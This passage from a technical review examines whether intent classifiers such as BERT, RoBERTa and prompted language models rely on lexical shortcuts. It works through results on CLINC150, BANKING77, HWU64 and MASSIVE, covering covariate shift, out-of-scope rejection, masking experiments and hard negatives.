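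The experiment with near-duplicates has the same weakness. Arora and colleagues removed 45% of the training queries for SOFMattress and Powerplay11 but 31% for Curekart, where the losses were smallest. They didn't compare this with removing the same number of queries at random, which would also have lowered accuracy. Near-duplicates can also help a classifier. If "mattress cost" is removed because the training set already contains "price of mattress", the classifier may lose its only example with the word "cost". Needing to see both words is a failure to generalise, but it isn't a lexical shortcut, since both are good evidence of what the customer wants.

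### The same intents from other datasets

Requests from another dataset can provide new wording without the noise of live messages. The test is fair if the requests people make change but the correct label for any particular request stays the same. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) describes this condition, which researchers call covariate shift.

Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Benchmarking the Covariate Shift Robustness of Open-world Intent Classification Approaches*, built two such tests by reading through six datasets and grouping intents that seemed to mean the same thing. In CLINC14-COV, the training data and ordinary test set cover 14 intents from CLINC150, and a second test set has 30 requests per intent from other datasets. HWU12-COV covers 12 intents from HWU64 and MASSIVE, and its second test set has 90 requests per intent from other datasets. Both also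 include messages that fit none of the intents, which the classifier should reject.

The table shows F1 scores (out of 100) for the supported intents. The classifier is a fine-tuned BERT that rejects a message if its embedding is too far from the training examples.

| Training examples per intent | CLINC14-COV, same source | CLINC14-COV, other sources | HWU12-COV, same source | HWU12-COV, other sources |
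|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.5 | 67.0 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| 10 | 86.0 | 70.2 | 82.9 | 81.9 |
| All | 92.1 | 71.9 | 92.4 | 84.3 |

Additional examples seem to help less and less with unfamiliar requests. Going from ten examples to all 100 on CLINC14-COV adds six points for requests from the same source but less than two for those from other sources. The additional examples may teach the classifier wording peculiar to CLINC150, or they may just repeat phrases it has already learned. Khosla and Gangadharaiah suggest that classifiers with few examples may be more robust because the gap between the two test sets is smaller, but this is misleading because those classifiers also score lower on other sources.

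Most of the errors come from wrongly rejecting requests as fitting no intent. When Khosla and Gangadharaiah left out the messages that fit no intent, and the option to reject, BERT classified requests from other sources well for most intents. In one run it got only two of the 30 requests for "date" wrong, compared with 24 when rejection was included. The unfamiliar wording evidently lowered BERT's confidence far more often than it led BERT to choose a different intent.

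Samples of the errors suggest that classification depends on particular words. In the intent for declined cards, the five correctly classified requests from other sources all contain "card", as in "My card was not accepted", while the five errors, such as "Why was my Payment declined", do not. For definitions, BERT accepted "define framework" but not "give me the description about smartphone". It may have learned to require a keyword in every request for an intent. Such a lexical shortcut makes the classifier miss requests rather than confuse one intent with another.

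These samples are small, and the assumption that the right label stays the same doesn't always hold. A declined payment could be a bank transfer, for which BANKING77 has a separate intent. "Find a restaurant in fm that servec quiche" counts as a restaurant reservation, although the user doesn't ask for one. The "date" group combines CLINC150's separate intents for dates and times with a single HWU64 intent for both. Apart from setting, checking and removing alarms in HWU12-COV, the supported intents are mostly very different from each other, so neither test provides much evidence about close intents.

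### Newer results

Although the systems in all of these comparisons are old, progress on the *HINT3* chatbots has been surprisingly slow, at least for small models. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, 2025) combined DistilBERT with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, which made the final decision when DistilBERT's prediction was uncertain. Ganesh and colleagues tested 41 open language models of up to 9 billion parameters with no training examples.

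| Approach | SOFMattress | Curekart | Powerplay11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the five systems, 2020 | 73.5% | 84.0% | 66.5% |
| DistilBERT with fine-tuned Llama, 2025 | 75.9% | 83.0% | 55.7% |
| Best open model without examples, 2026 | 73.1% | 76.0% | 53.7% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The 2020 systems could hardly ever reject a message in this test, whereas the 2025 system often did, and Ganesh and colleagues' test sets differ in size from the original ones. The models in the last row had no training queries to learn shortcuts from, yet the best of them did about as well on SOFMattress as the best 2020 system, so some of the difficulty must lie in the messages and the definitions. The much larger models available in late 2026 would probably do better.

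Zaera and colleagues also tested their system on 6,492 messages from a chatbot in daily use, which they labelled by hand with 42 intents. When Llama made every final decision, it got 76.8% of the supported requests right without fine-tuning and 85.6% after fine-tuning on five examples per intent. The same kind of fine-tuning lowered accuracy on all three *HINT3* chatbots, for example from 80.6% to 74.3% on SOFMattress. One possible reason is that specialists wrote the *HINT3* examples, so the model learned wording that customers don't use. But fine-tuning also taught Llama to reject more messages, which alone could have caused the drop.

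In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) of Amazon took training examples from a shopping assistant and tested classifiers on customers' questions from the same assistant and from a question-and-answer forum. SetFit, a fine-tuned sentence encoder, had an F1 score of 0.617 on the assistant's questions and 0.462 on the forum's, which they take as a sign that small encoders generalise poorly. Claude 3 Haiku, with some of the training examples in its prompt, fell less, from 0.715 to 0.619. However, Mistral 7B, another language model with examples in its prompt, fell more than SetFit, from 0.624 to 0.453. Poor generalisation therefore isn't specific to fine-tuned classifiers, and the forum questions may just be harder.

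Customers also change their wording depending on whether they think they are talking to a person or a chatbot. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared first messages to Amazon's human agents with messages to its chatbots, using a language model to rate the style. Messages to people scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar, but about the same for clarity and useful detail. If a classifier had learned to associate "please" with one intent from conversations with human agents, that cue would therefore be less useful in a chatbot.

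The difference in style between training and test messages seems to have a modest effect on accuracy. Zhang and Yu trained a language model on 13,000 messages to human agents and tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. Adding blunter and more formal versions of every training message improved accuracy by 2.9% relative to the original, though this also tripled the amount of training data. Rewriting the chatbot messages to resemble the training data lowered accuracy by 1.9%. If style were the main problem, rewriting should have helped, unless it also removed details that the classifier needed.

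Speech recognition errors also produce unfamiliar wording. Rodrigues and Vas had a synthetic voice read 120 CLINC150 requests, added noise and transcribed the recordings. With the loudest noise, about 29% of the words were wrong. The accuracy of a word-counting classifier fell from 92.5% to 80.0%, while that of Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given no labelled examples, fell from 98.3% to 92.5%. Haiku can often recover the intended word from a garbled one. The experiment didn't include a fine-tuned encoder, so it can't separate how much Haiku benefits from pretraining and how much from having no labelled examples to learn shortcuts from.

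### Why a fall in accuracy doesn't identify the cause

All of these tests show brittleness, meaning that a classifier with a high score on familiar requests can do much worse when people word the same requests differently. But a classifier can be brittle without using a shortcut. For example, one classifier may get "wake me up at nine am on friday" wrong because it learned that only requests with "alarm" set an alarm, even though its training data contained several with "wake me up". Another may get it wrong because its training data had no examples with that phrase. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but the first classifier needs training that changes which words it uses, while the second just needs more examples.

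The cause is clear only when someone knows how the system works. *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course* (2026) describes a detector that recognises students' intents only by handwritten patterns. On requests for an explanation, its F1 score was 44 out of 100 for artificial queries and 17 for real ones. Every real query it assigned to this intent belonged there, but it found only 9% of the real requests, those with standard phrases. This is much like BERT's failure to recognise queries about declined cards when they lack the word "card". It differs from confusing card_arrival with card_delivery_estimate, where the classifier recognises the topic but picks the wrong related intent.

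Real messages can be easier to match by keyword than artificial ones. In the help system that *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) examines, real queries averaged seven words and were typically keyword phrases that matched the right article directly. Artificial queries were longer and more varied in vocabulary, and simple word matching worked worse on them. The task was to find articles rather than classify intents, but short messages to a bank's chatbot could likewise contain keywords that point directly to the right intent. A classifier that relied heavily on keywords might then score well on live traffic, and the score wouldn't reveal the shortcut.

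A more direct test keeps the intent and the type of writer the same and changes only the vocabulary. Khosla and Gangadharaiah describe a 2020 experiment by Larson and other researchers in which crowd workers rephrased test requests without using certain key words. Classifiers trained on the standard datasets performed poorly on the rephrased requests. This ties the errors to particular words much more closely than a change of dataset does. But a banned word such as "card" may be good evidence of the intent, and losing good evidence should make any classifier less accurate. Showing that a word misled the classifier would also require requests in which the same word appears with a different intent.

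## Tests with requests that resemble a supported intent but belong to none

A request that contains an intent's typical words but belongs to no supported intent can test whether those words mislead a classifier. Li, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification*, give the example "can i track my sent documents". "Track" and "sent" are common in BANKING77's requests for card_arrival, but this question is not about a bank card, so the classifier should reject it as out of scope.

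Out-of-scope requests can be near or far. A question about the weather is far from anything a bank's chatbot supports, while a near request shares its topic or vocabulary with a supported intent. The out-of-scope requests in CLINC150 are mostly far. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, checked 100 of them and found only four related to banking and none related to credit cards. (This is not the team that tested negations and implicatures.)

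### Rejection by a confidence threshold

The simplest way to reject out-of-scope requests is to set a threshold δ and accept the most probable intent only if its probability is above δ. Zhang and colleagues chose the δ that gave the highest sum of accuracy and recall on development data. Accuracy is measured on supported requests, and a wrongly rejected request counts as an error. Recall is the share of out-of-scope requests that the classifier rejects. They also report precision, the share of rejected requests that were out of scope.

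This method's weakness is that softmax only compares the intents with each other. Marín (2026) points out in *ZeroPoint* that adding the same amount to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Scores of 4, 3 and −2 give the first intent a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of −6, −7 and −12. Training doesn't set the overall level either, because the loss depends only on the differences between scores. A high probability therefore means only that one intent fits better than the others, and all of them may fit badly.

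Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with "How do I balance on the river bank?", sent to a personal finance chatbot. Suppose a word-counting classifier has ten intents, and "balance" and "bank" together give the account-balance intent a score of 5 and the other nine a score of 0. The probability of the account-balance intent is then e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 0.94. "River" never appeared in training, so it does not affect any score. A neural encoder may well distinguish a river bank from a financial institution. But if the training data contains only supported requests, training does not reward the classifier for using that distinction to lower its confidence.

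Thresholds on word overlap have a related problem, because overlap mostly measures how familiar the wording is, which is a poor guide to whether the system supports the request. Lee (2026), in *Selection Is Retrieval, Abstention Is Not*, tested a word-matching search over 70 actions on a device. The search always returned the nearest action, and it chose one for 134 of 150 requests that the device should have passed to a server. Lee then trained a filter on the matching scores and request length. It separated supported from unsupported requests with an AUC of 0.959 when the supported requests used the same vocabulary as the list of actions. When the supported requests paraphrased that vocabulary, the AUC fell to 0.697, compared with 0.806 for similarities from a sentence encoder.

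The best threshold also depends on how serious each kind of error is. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026), a study of voice assistants, treats accepting an out-of-scope request as the more serious error because it can trigger an intrusive action. Wrongly rejecting a request usually leads only to a clarifying question. Zhang and colleagues' rule gives supported accuracy and recall equal weight, so it may accept more requests than a bank would want.

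### Near and far requests in BANKING77-OOS

Zhang and colleagues created near out-of-scope requests by removing 27 randomly chosen intents from BANKING77's training data and keeping the other 50 as supported intents. The classifier should reject any request for a removed intent. The researchers called this version BANKING77-OOS and used CLINC150's out-of-scope requests as far out-of-scope requests. The table shows their results for RoBERTa.

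| Training examples per intent | Out-of-scope requests | Accuracy on supported requests | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | near | 43.0% | 83.1% | 46.3% |
| 5 | far | 62.1% | 93.9% | 68.7% |
| 10 | near | 59.7% | 79.1% | 55.8% |
| 10 | far | 70.3% | 94.0% | 73.3% |

RoBERTa achieved its 83.1% recall on near requests by rejecting many requests, including supported ones. The near test has 2,000 supported requests and 1,080 out-of-scope ones. The scores imply that RoBERTa correctly rejected about 900 out-of-scope requests and wrongly rejected about 1,040 supported ones, more than half of the supported total. Rejecting every request would have given a precision of 35%, not far below RoBERTa's 46.3%. In the far test, it wrongly rejected only about 430 supported requests.

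Zhang and colleagues also held out five of the 15 intents in each of two CLINC150 domains, banking and credit cards, this time choosing intents similar to some of the remaining ten. With five training examples per intent in the banking domain, RoBERTa's accuracy on supported requests was 83.8% in both tests, which makes its error rates on unsupported requests easier to compare. It accepted 21.6% of the near requests and 3.0% of the far ones. More training data didn't clearly solve the problem, since RoBERTa's confidence on the near requests was higher with the full training set.

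These results are for older encoders, but a better encoder can't fix one problem with BANKING77-OOS. Its 27 missing intents include card_delivery_estimate, while card_arrival remains supported. Because of the inconsistent labels described earlier, the classifier must reject some questions about delivery times and accept nearly identical ones. Some of the failures counted on near requests are therefore disagreements with these labels.

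### Masking the shared words

Unsupported requests that resemble a supported intent often share words with it, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether those words cause the errors. They used RoBERTa with the full training set and the development data for the CLINC150 banking domain. RoBERTa tended to assign requests for a missing intent to particular supported intents. For example, it often confused bill_due, which is about when a bill is due, with bill_balance, about how much the customer owes.

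For the three most confused pairs, they listed the words that both intents used, leaving out stop words. They replaced the five most common ones with the symbol that RoBERTa uses for a hidden word, and ran the classifier again on the masked requests. Most of the confused pairs stayed confused. They print two masked requests, one of them from the credit-card domain:

| Missing intent | Similar supported intent | Masked words | Masked request | Prediction |
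|---|---|---|---|---|
| bill_due | bill_balance | bill, pay, need, know, due | "i ___ to ___ what day i ___ to ___ my water ___" | bill_balance (0.84) |
| improve_credit_score | credit_score | credit, score, tell, want, like | "i'd ___ to make my ___ ___ better" | credit_limit_change (0.86) |

This result casts doubt on the explanation that *Hybrid Attribution Priors* gives for errors between intents with shared keywords. If RoBERTa chose bill_balance because of the word "bill", hiding that word should have helped. The error may instead have come from closeness in meaning, with the classifier using the rest of the sentence to identify the request as one about a household bill and then choosing the closest supported intent.

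But the remaining words could also be shortcuts. "Water" may be much more common in training requests for bill_balance than for the other nine intents, so masking "bill" would only leave the classifier with the next-best clue. Zhang and colleagues masked only five words because masking ten or fifteen would have left very little of some requests.

RoBERTa may also have predicted the hidden words, as it was pretrained to do. "Bill" is an obvious way to complete "my water ___", especially after "what day". If the encoder fills the gap internally, masking the word does not remove the information it carries.

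Another possible explanation is that the masked text was too unlike the text the model was fine-tuned on. Mask tokens are common in pretraining, but ordinary fine-tuning on customer requests includes none. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that a model's predictions on such text depend partly on arbitrary factors in training, such as its random initial weights, because it has never learned to classify text with gaps. This could explain the high confidence in credit_limit_change, even though a different intent shares the masked words. It explains less well why some pairs stayed confused, since arbitrary predictions should have spread the requests over more intents.

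The experiment is therefore good evidence against the simplest claim, that a classifier confuses two intents only because these five words are present, but weak evidence against lexical shortcuts in general. Zhang and colleagues do not report masking five other words for comparison, which would have shown how much masking alone affects the predictions.

### A cleaner experiment

Hase and colleagues include texts with hidden words in training so that such texts are no longer unusual inputs for the model. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label and between 50 and 95% of the words hidden. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Short requests would need milder masking, because a classifier that learned to assign bill_balance to a seven-word request with six words hidden would probably accept even more out-of-scope requests.

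Even if the encoder were familiar with gaps, it could still predict the missing words, so rewording the requests would be better. "What day do I need to pay my water bill?" and "When does the water company want its money?" both ask for a due date, and the classifier should reject both if bill_due is not supported. Only the first contains the shared words "need", "pay" and "bill". People could write a few hundred such pairs, along with control pairs that change the same number of words but keep the shared ones.

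If the shared words cause the errors, removing them should lower the probability the classifier assigns to bill_balance more than the control edits do, and fewer requests should pass the same threshold. Researchers would also need to reword genuine bill_balance requests in the same way. If the classifier rejected those just as often, the test would only show that it is less confident about unfamiliar wording.

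As in the balancing test described earlier, researchers could also rewrite half of the bill_balance examples without the word "bill" and retrain the classifier. Repeating the training with several sets of random starting weights would show whether any drop in wrongly accepted requests was larger than the usual variation between runs.

### Hard negatives written by ChatGPT

The missing intents in BANKING77-OOS resemble the supported ones in both meaning and vocabulary. Li and colleagues separated the two to some extent by having ChatGPT write hard negatives, which are out-of-scope requests designed to look like supported ones. They used GPT-3.5 in 2023 and followed these steps:

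1. They found the five most common words in each intent's training requests, leaving out stop words and very short words.
2. They gave ChatGPT the name of the intent, five example requests and two of the five words. ChatGPT had to write a question that contained both words but was unrelated to the intent.
3. They asked ChatGPT whether the question was related to that intent after all, and then whether it was related to any other intent in the dataset.
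4. They read the remaining questions and removed those that were in scope.

Across five datasets, 3,779 of the 11,080 questions passed ChatGPT's checks. Li and colleagues removed another 47, which left 3,732, including 734 for BANKING77. The selection was strict, so most labels are probably right. One of the questions for HWU64's alarm_set is "what are some tips to wake up refreshed tomorrow", which contains "wake" and "tomorrow" but doesn't ask for an alarm.

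They then tested a BERT classifier trained only on supported requests. The table shows how many out-of-scope requests it accepted when the threshold was low enough to accept 95% of the supported ones. The general requests come from CLINC150.

| Dataset | General requests accepted | Hard negatives accepted |
|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 20.5% | 63.9% |
| CLINC150 | 12.1% | 32.6% |
| SNIPS | 22.3% | 40.0% |
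| ATIS | 17.9% | 24.5% |
| HWU64 | 39.2% | 46.2% |

The BANKING77 result is some of the better evidence that words typical of an intent mislead a classifier. Few of these questions are about anything a bank does, so similar meaning is a less convincing explanation here than it is for bill_due. The small difference on HWU64 suggests that the effect varies a lot between datasets, but only 16% of the HWU64 questions passed the checks, and those may have been unusually easy to reject.

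The comparison doesn't control for ChatGPT's style. Even without the keywords, ChatGPT's short questions may resemble BANKING77 requests more than the general out-of-scope requests do. Another set of ChatGPT questions, without words typical of any intent, would separate the effect of the keywords from that of the style. The acceptance rates also don't show which intent the classifier chose when it wrongly accepted a request. If "track" and "sent" misled it, it should have chosen card_arrival in particular.

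### Training on out-of-scope requests

Li and colleagues also added 80% of the out-of-scope requests to the training data and tested on the rest. The table shows the AUC for separating supported from out-of-scope requests by confidence.

| Dataset | Out-of-scope test requests | No out-of-scope training | General requests added | Hard negatives added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | general | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.989 | 0.996 |
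| BANKING77 | hard negatives | 0.810 | 0.874 | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| CLINC150 | general | 0.968 | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| CLINC150 | hard negatives | 0.914 | 0.916 | 0.988 | 0.990 |
| HWU64 | general | 0.921 | 0.965 | 0.924 | 0.961 |
| HWU64 | hard negatives | 0.917 | 0.927 | 0.985 | 0.986 |

Training on general requests helped little with hard negatives, especially on CLINC150. Training on hard negatives made them almost perfectly separable, but this probably overstates the benefit. ChatGPT wrote up to four questions for each pair of words, so very similar questions could appear in both the training and test data. BERT may also have learned to recognise ChatGPT's phrasing, such as "what are some tips", which would be a new lexical shortcut for rejecting requests. The improvement on general requests for BANKING77, from 0.964 to 0.989, suggests that BERT also learned something more useful, but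 there was hardly any such improvement for HWU64.

Arora and colleagues at Amazon made out-of-scope training examples by deleting keywords from supported requests or replacing them with random letters, so "looking for a gaming laptop" could become "looking for a". Adding these examples raised SetFit's average recall on out-of-scope requests from 37.8% to 48.9% over six datasets. They expected the method to keep the classifier from relying on spurious patterns. It should stop the classifier from accepting a request just because it contains "looking for a", but it may also teach the classifier that a supported request must contain a keyword. Li and colleagues' hard negatives teach it that a keyword isn't enough, which is more relevant to requests that only resemble a supported intent.

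An earlier method, *MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2020), works on the keywords more directly. It trains a classifier to guess hidden keywords from their context, and to spread its probability evenly over the labels when much of the context is missing. Moon and colleagues tested it on Amazon reviews of 50 kinds of product, a quarter of which were supported. The AUC for detecting reviews of unsupported products rose from 0.806 to 0.855. Training only to guess keywords raised it to 0.833, but training to guess randomly chosen words left it at 0.805. The choice of words therefore made a difference. Zhang and colleagues' experiment lacks this kind of control. However, product reviews are much longer than customer requests, so they contain far more context to learn from.

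Marín's results also show that training on examples with no right answer helps. On eight tests with the same encoder, a plain softmax with a threshold made the right decision 61.3% of the time. A classifier with an added "none" class, trained partly on lists without the right option, reached 69.6%. A more elaborate method that fixes the score of "none" at zero reached 69.7%, so nearly all the improvement came from the training examples.

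### Near requests and newer language models

A prompted language model can reject a request without a threshold if "none of these" is one of its options. This works well for requests that are far from any supported intent. Rodrigues and Vas found that Claude Haiku 4.5, without labelled examples, rejected 85.6% of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests, compared with 58.1% for a RoBERTa model trained on out-of-scope examples. Haiku was less accurate on supported requests, at 89.2% compared with 96.0%, so part of its higher rejection rate may reflect a general tendency to reject more requests.

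Near requests are much harder than far ones, even for recent models. In Marín's tests from October 2026, models assigned each support ticket to one of eight or nine queues or chose "None of these". Half of the tickets had a correct queue on the list. For the other half, Marín removed the correct queue in the near test and replaced the tickets with film reviews and newsgroup posts in the far test. A confident mistake means choosing a queue with at least 90% confidence when none is correct.

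| Model | Right decisions, near | Right decisions, far | Confident mistakes, near | Confident mistakes, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.7% | 69.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17.3% | 67.7% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21.0% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 19.0% | 65.0% | 61.3% | 3.3% |

Opus rejected at most 37% of the tickets without a correct queue in the near test, and the real figure is probably close to zero. The 37% assumes that all its correct decisions were rejections. But if Opus rejected all the unrelated texts in the far test, it must have found the correct queue for about 39% of the other tickets there, and a similar success rate in the near test would account for all its correct decisions. Opus rarely made these mistakes with high confidence, whereas Sol usually did, so a 90% confidence threshold would have stopped nearly all of Opus's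 mistakes but only about a third of Sol's.

These models had no labelled tickets to learn lexical shortcuts from, so accepting near requests does not by itself show that a classifier relies on such shortcuts. The queues may also overlap. When the right queue is missing, choosing a similar one that could handle the ticket is reasonable, and a person might do the same. The low success rate on tickets that have a right queue also suggests that the boundaries between the queues are unclear.

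Labelled examples can teach a model some of these boundaries. Marín's small model separated unrelated texts from supported tickets almost perfectly (AUC 0.993), but it did no better than guessing on tickets whose correct queue was missing (AUC 0.508). Fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled tickets raised the AUC on those tickets to 0.705.

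## Language models given only the intent names

A language model given only intent names and no labelled requests cannot have learned from training examples how often particular words happen to appear under each intent in a dataset. When it confuses the same two intents as a trained classifier, those word counts are not needed to explain the confusion, and similar meanings, overlapping definitions and wrong labels become more likely causes.

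The argument has some gaps. Two classifiers can make the same error for different reasons, so the trained one could still rely on a shortcut. Prompted models also learn word associations from ordinary text, and their pretraining data may include the public benchmarks. Memorised labels would mostly prevent errors, though, so a prompted model's remaining confusions are more informative than its accuracy.

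### One confusion in 21 models

Ganesh and colleagues looked for recurring confusions in the 41 open models they tested on MASSIVE. Their prompt contained the request, the full list of intent names without descriptions, and an instruction to reply with a name only. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the correct intent's name, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles.

Labelling play_music requests as music_query was the most frequent error for 21 of the 41 models and among the three most frequent for 26, even though 60 intents allow 3,540 possible confusions, counting each direction separately. These models came from at least ten families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, so Ganesh and colleagues consider a fault in one design or training procedure unlikely. They suspect that the two intents overlap in meaning or lack adequate definitions, and suggest adding definitions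 to the prompt or also reporting accuracy with the two intents merged.

Poor names seem a better explanation than overlapping intents. Someone who asks for a song wants to hear it, while someone who asks what is playing wants an answer. But the prompt calls every request a "user query" and puts the word "Query" in front of it, and in that sense "play some jazz" is a music query. This would also explain the direction of the error. Replacing "query" with "message" in the prompt, or renaming the intent "ask about music", would test this explanation.

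However, MASSIVE has other intents with "query" in their names, such as alarm_query, and they did not produce an equally common error. Requests for music may simply be more frequent in the 500 test requests, which would give the models more chances to get them wrong. The 41 models' errors are also not independent, because the models learned from much the same web text. Ganesh and colleagues did not test trained classifiers, so it is unclear whether those also confuse the two music intents.

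The models also scored lower on BANKING77 than on CLINC150, even though CLINC150 has nearly twice as many intents. The best score was 70.8% on BANKING77 and 83.6% on CLINC150, and the average scores were 38.8% and 46.8%. This fits the idea that close intents are difficult even without misleading training examples. Part of the difference may come from BANKING77's long intent names, which are harder to reproduce exactly.

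### What labelled examples add

El Assadi and colleagues found that the best nearest-neighbour classifier was more accurate on average than the best prompted model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their scores for individual tasks don't support their claim that the gap widens on tasks with many similar labels, such as BANKING77 and the MASSIVE intents. The table compares Gemini with SFR-2, the encoder with the best average.

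| Task | Labels | SFR-2 with labelled neighbours | Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 3 | 78.9% | 64.2% | 14.7 |
| MASSIVE scenarios | 18 | 90.5% | 79.4% | 11.1 |
| Counterfactuals in Amazon reviews | 2 | 92.7% | 84.8% | 7.9 |
| BANKING77 | 77 | 90.1% | 85.0% | 5.1 |
| MTOP domains | 11 | 98.3% | 95.5% | 2.8 |
| Toxic comments | 2 | 91.9% | 89.6% | 2.3 |
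| MASSIVE intents | 60 | 86.3% | 84.9% | 1.4 |
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | 97.6% | 98.0% | −0.4 |

The gap on BANKING77 is slightly below the average of 5.6 points. Replacing SFR-2 with the best encoder for each task raises the BANKING77 gap to 6.6 points, which is still below the new average of 6.9.

The two MASSIVE tasks use the same kind of request with two sets of labels. Gemini was 1.4 points behind on the 60 intents but 11.1 behind on the 18 broader scenarios. If labelled examples were mainly useful for separating close intents, the gap should be larger on the 60 intents. A more likely explanation is that the scenario names are less informative about which requests belong where. One scenario is called "iot", for "internet of things". When a user asked in German about the brightness setting of a screen, Gemini chose "iot", with the reasoning that the question concerned the state of a device.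 The dataset counts that as an error, although the scenario's name doesn't exclude such a request.

Given only the intent names, Gemini beat 17 of the 26 encoders on BANKING77, even though the nearest-neighbour classifiers using those encoders had thousands of labelled requests. The performance of such a classifier therefore depends heavily on how well its encoder groups requests with the same purpose.

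El Assadi and colleagues also gave a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, five labelled examples in its prompt. Its accuracy on BANKING77 fell from 83.1% to 16.5%. Five examples leave at least 72 of the 77 intents without one, and the labels in the examples may have biased the model toward those answers. The experiment used too few examples to support El Assadi and colleagues' conclusion that more probably wouldn't help. GPT-4's nine-point gain from better-chosen examples, described earlier, suggests that examples help when every intent has some.

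### "How do I locate my card?"

One BANKING77 request shows how labelled neighbours can help. A customer asks, "How do I locate my card?" Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that the customer had misplaced the card and chose lost_or_stolen_card, but the correct label is card_arrival.

Gemini's answer is reasonable, because people try to locate things they have lost and the request doesn't mention a new card, an order or the post. But the annotators put many requests about tracking a card under card_arrival, and El Assadi and colleagues report that requests about locating a card are labelled the same way in the training data. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds stored requests such as "Where is my card?" and copies their card_arrival label, without having to determine whether the card is in the post or lost.

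Surface matching can reproduce a dataset's convention where a sensible reading fails. Whether this counts as a lexical shortcut depends on what customers of that bank usually mean. If nearly everyone who asks how to locate a card is waiting for a new one, the classifier has learned something useful about customers, but the convention may only reflect how the annotators sorted an ambiguous phrase. "I can't locate my card" would be a good test, since it points more clearly to a loss but keeps most of the wording. A classifier that still chose card_arrival would be relying too much on the wording of neighbouring examples.

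Gemini 3 Flash chose card_arrival for the original request. El Assadi and colleagues suggest that Pro reasoned beyond the plain reading, while Flash, which reasons less, did not. One request is weak evidence for this explanation. Across all of BANKING77, Pro was slightly more accurate than Flash, and reducing Flash's reasoning changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point. The request and its label could also have been in Flash's pretraining data.

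On a second request, "Is there a way to know when my card will arrive?", both Gemini models chose card_delivery_estimate instead of the labeled intent, card_arrival. Teng and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 2 often confused the same pair. Judging by the intent names, card_delivery_estimate fits the request better than card_arrival does, so the inconsistent labels described earlier explain the Gemini models' error much better than a lexical shortcut does.

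An example from MASSIVE shows how a trained classifier could benefit from relying on particular words. Pro classified the request "remind me about my schedule for the afternoon" as a question about what is in the calendar, but the dataset labels it as a request to set a reminder. A classifier that had learned to associate "remind me" with setting reminders would match the label, even though the user may well have wanted to hear the schedule.

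El Assadi and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations and acknowledge that estimating how often such cases occur would take a systematic analysis of the errors.

### Matching words in the request to the intent's name

A model given the intent names in its prompt can take a different shortcut by choosing the name that shares the most words with the request. This requires no training examples, and it often works because people who want to activate a card tend to say "activate" and "card". It fails when a request contains words from the wrong name, or when the right name uses words that customers don't.

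An older method shows how a model might learn this. Lamanov, Burnyshev and colleagues (2022), in *Template-based Approach to Zero-shot Intent Recognition*, trained RoBERTa on pairs consisting of an intent name and a request. RoBERTa had to predict whether the two belonged together. To classify a new request x, the system paired it with every intent name y and chose the one with the highest probability of a match:

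y* = argmax_y P(match | y, x)

Because the intent name is part of the input, the system can handle intents that have no training requests. Lamanov and colleagues trained it on 112 of the 150 CLINC150 intents and tested it on all of them. It correctly classified 94.6% of requests for the intents it was trained on and 66.1% for the other 38.

This kind of training can reward word matching. For an intent named "book hotel", a matching request might be "I need to book a hotel in Leeds", while a randomly chosen request from another intent might be about the weather. A rule that accepts any request that shares a word with the name would classify both correctly, but it would also wrongly accept "I need to book a flight" because of the word "book". Lamanov and colleagues included such cases by looking for requests from other intents that closely resembled a genuine example. This should discourage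 simple word matching, although the accuracy scores don't show how much of it remained.

They also turned the names into sentences, so that "book hotel" became "the user wants to book a hotel". On CLINC150, this raised accuracy on the 38 new intents from 66.1% to 69.2% and lowered it on the familiar ones from 94.6% to 92.7%. The added words are nearly the same for every intent, so they can't help a system that only counts shared words. The gain on new intents therefore suggests that RoBERTa did more than count shared words. The sentences may have helped because they were closer to the text it had learned from.

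In another experiment, they trained the system only on automatic paraphrases of the intent names, with no real requests. One paraphrase of "get alarms" was "What's the best way to get an alarm?", which repeats both words of the name. Training on such examples would encourage word matching much more than training on customers' own requests, which often use different words from the name.

Newer models don't seem to rely on matching alone. The table applies the rule to the three card_arrival requests that El Assadi and colleagues print, leaving out stop words and treating different forms of a word as the same.

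| Request | Name with the most shared words | Gemini 3.1 Pro's choice |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I locate my card?" | none stands out | lost_or_stolen_card |
| "Is there a way to know when my card will arrive?" | card_arrival | card_delivery_estimate |
| "I still have not received my new card, I ordered over a week ago." | order_physical_card | card_arrival |

The only useful word in the first request is "card", which appears in more than twenty intent names. In the other two, Gemini did not choose the name that shared the most words with the request. That name was the dataset's label for the second request, but it was wrong for the third, which Gemini classified correctly. These three selected requests show that Gemini doesn't always choose the name that shares the most words, though it may still use word matching on other requests.

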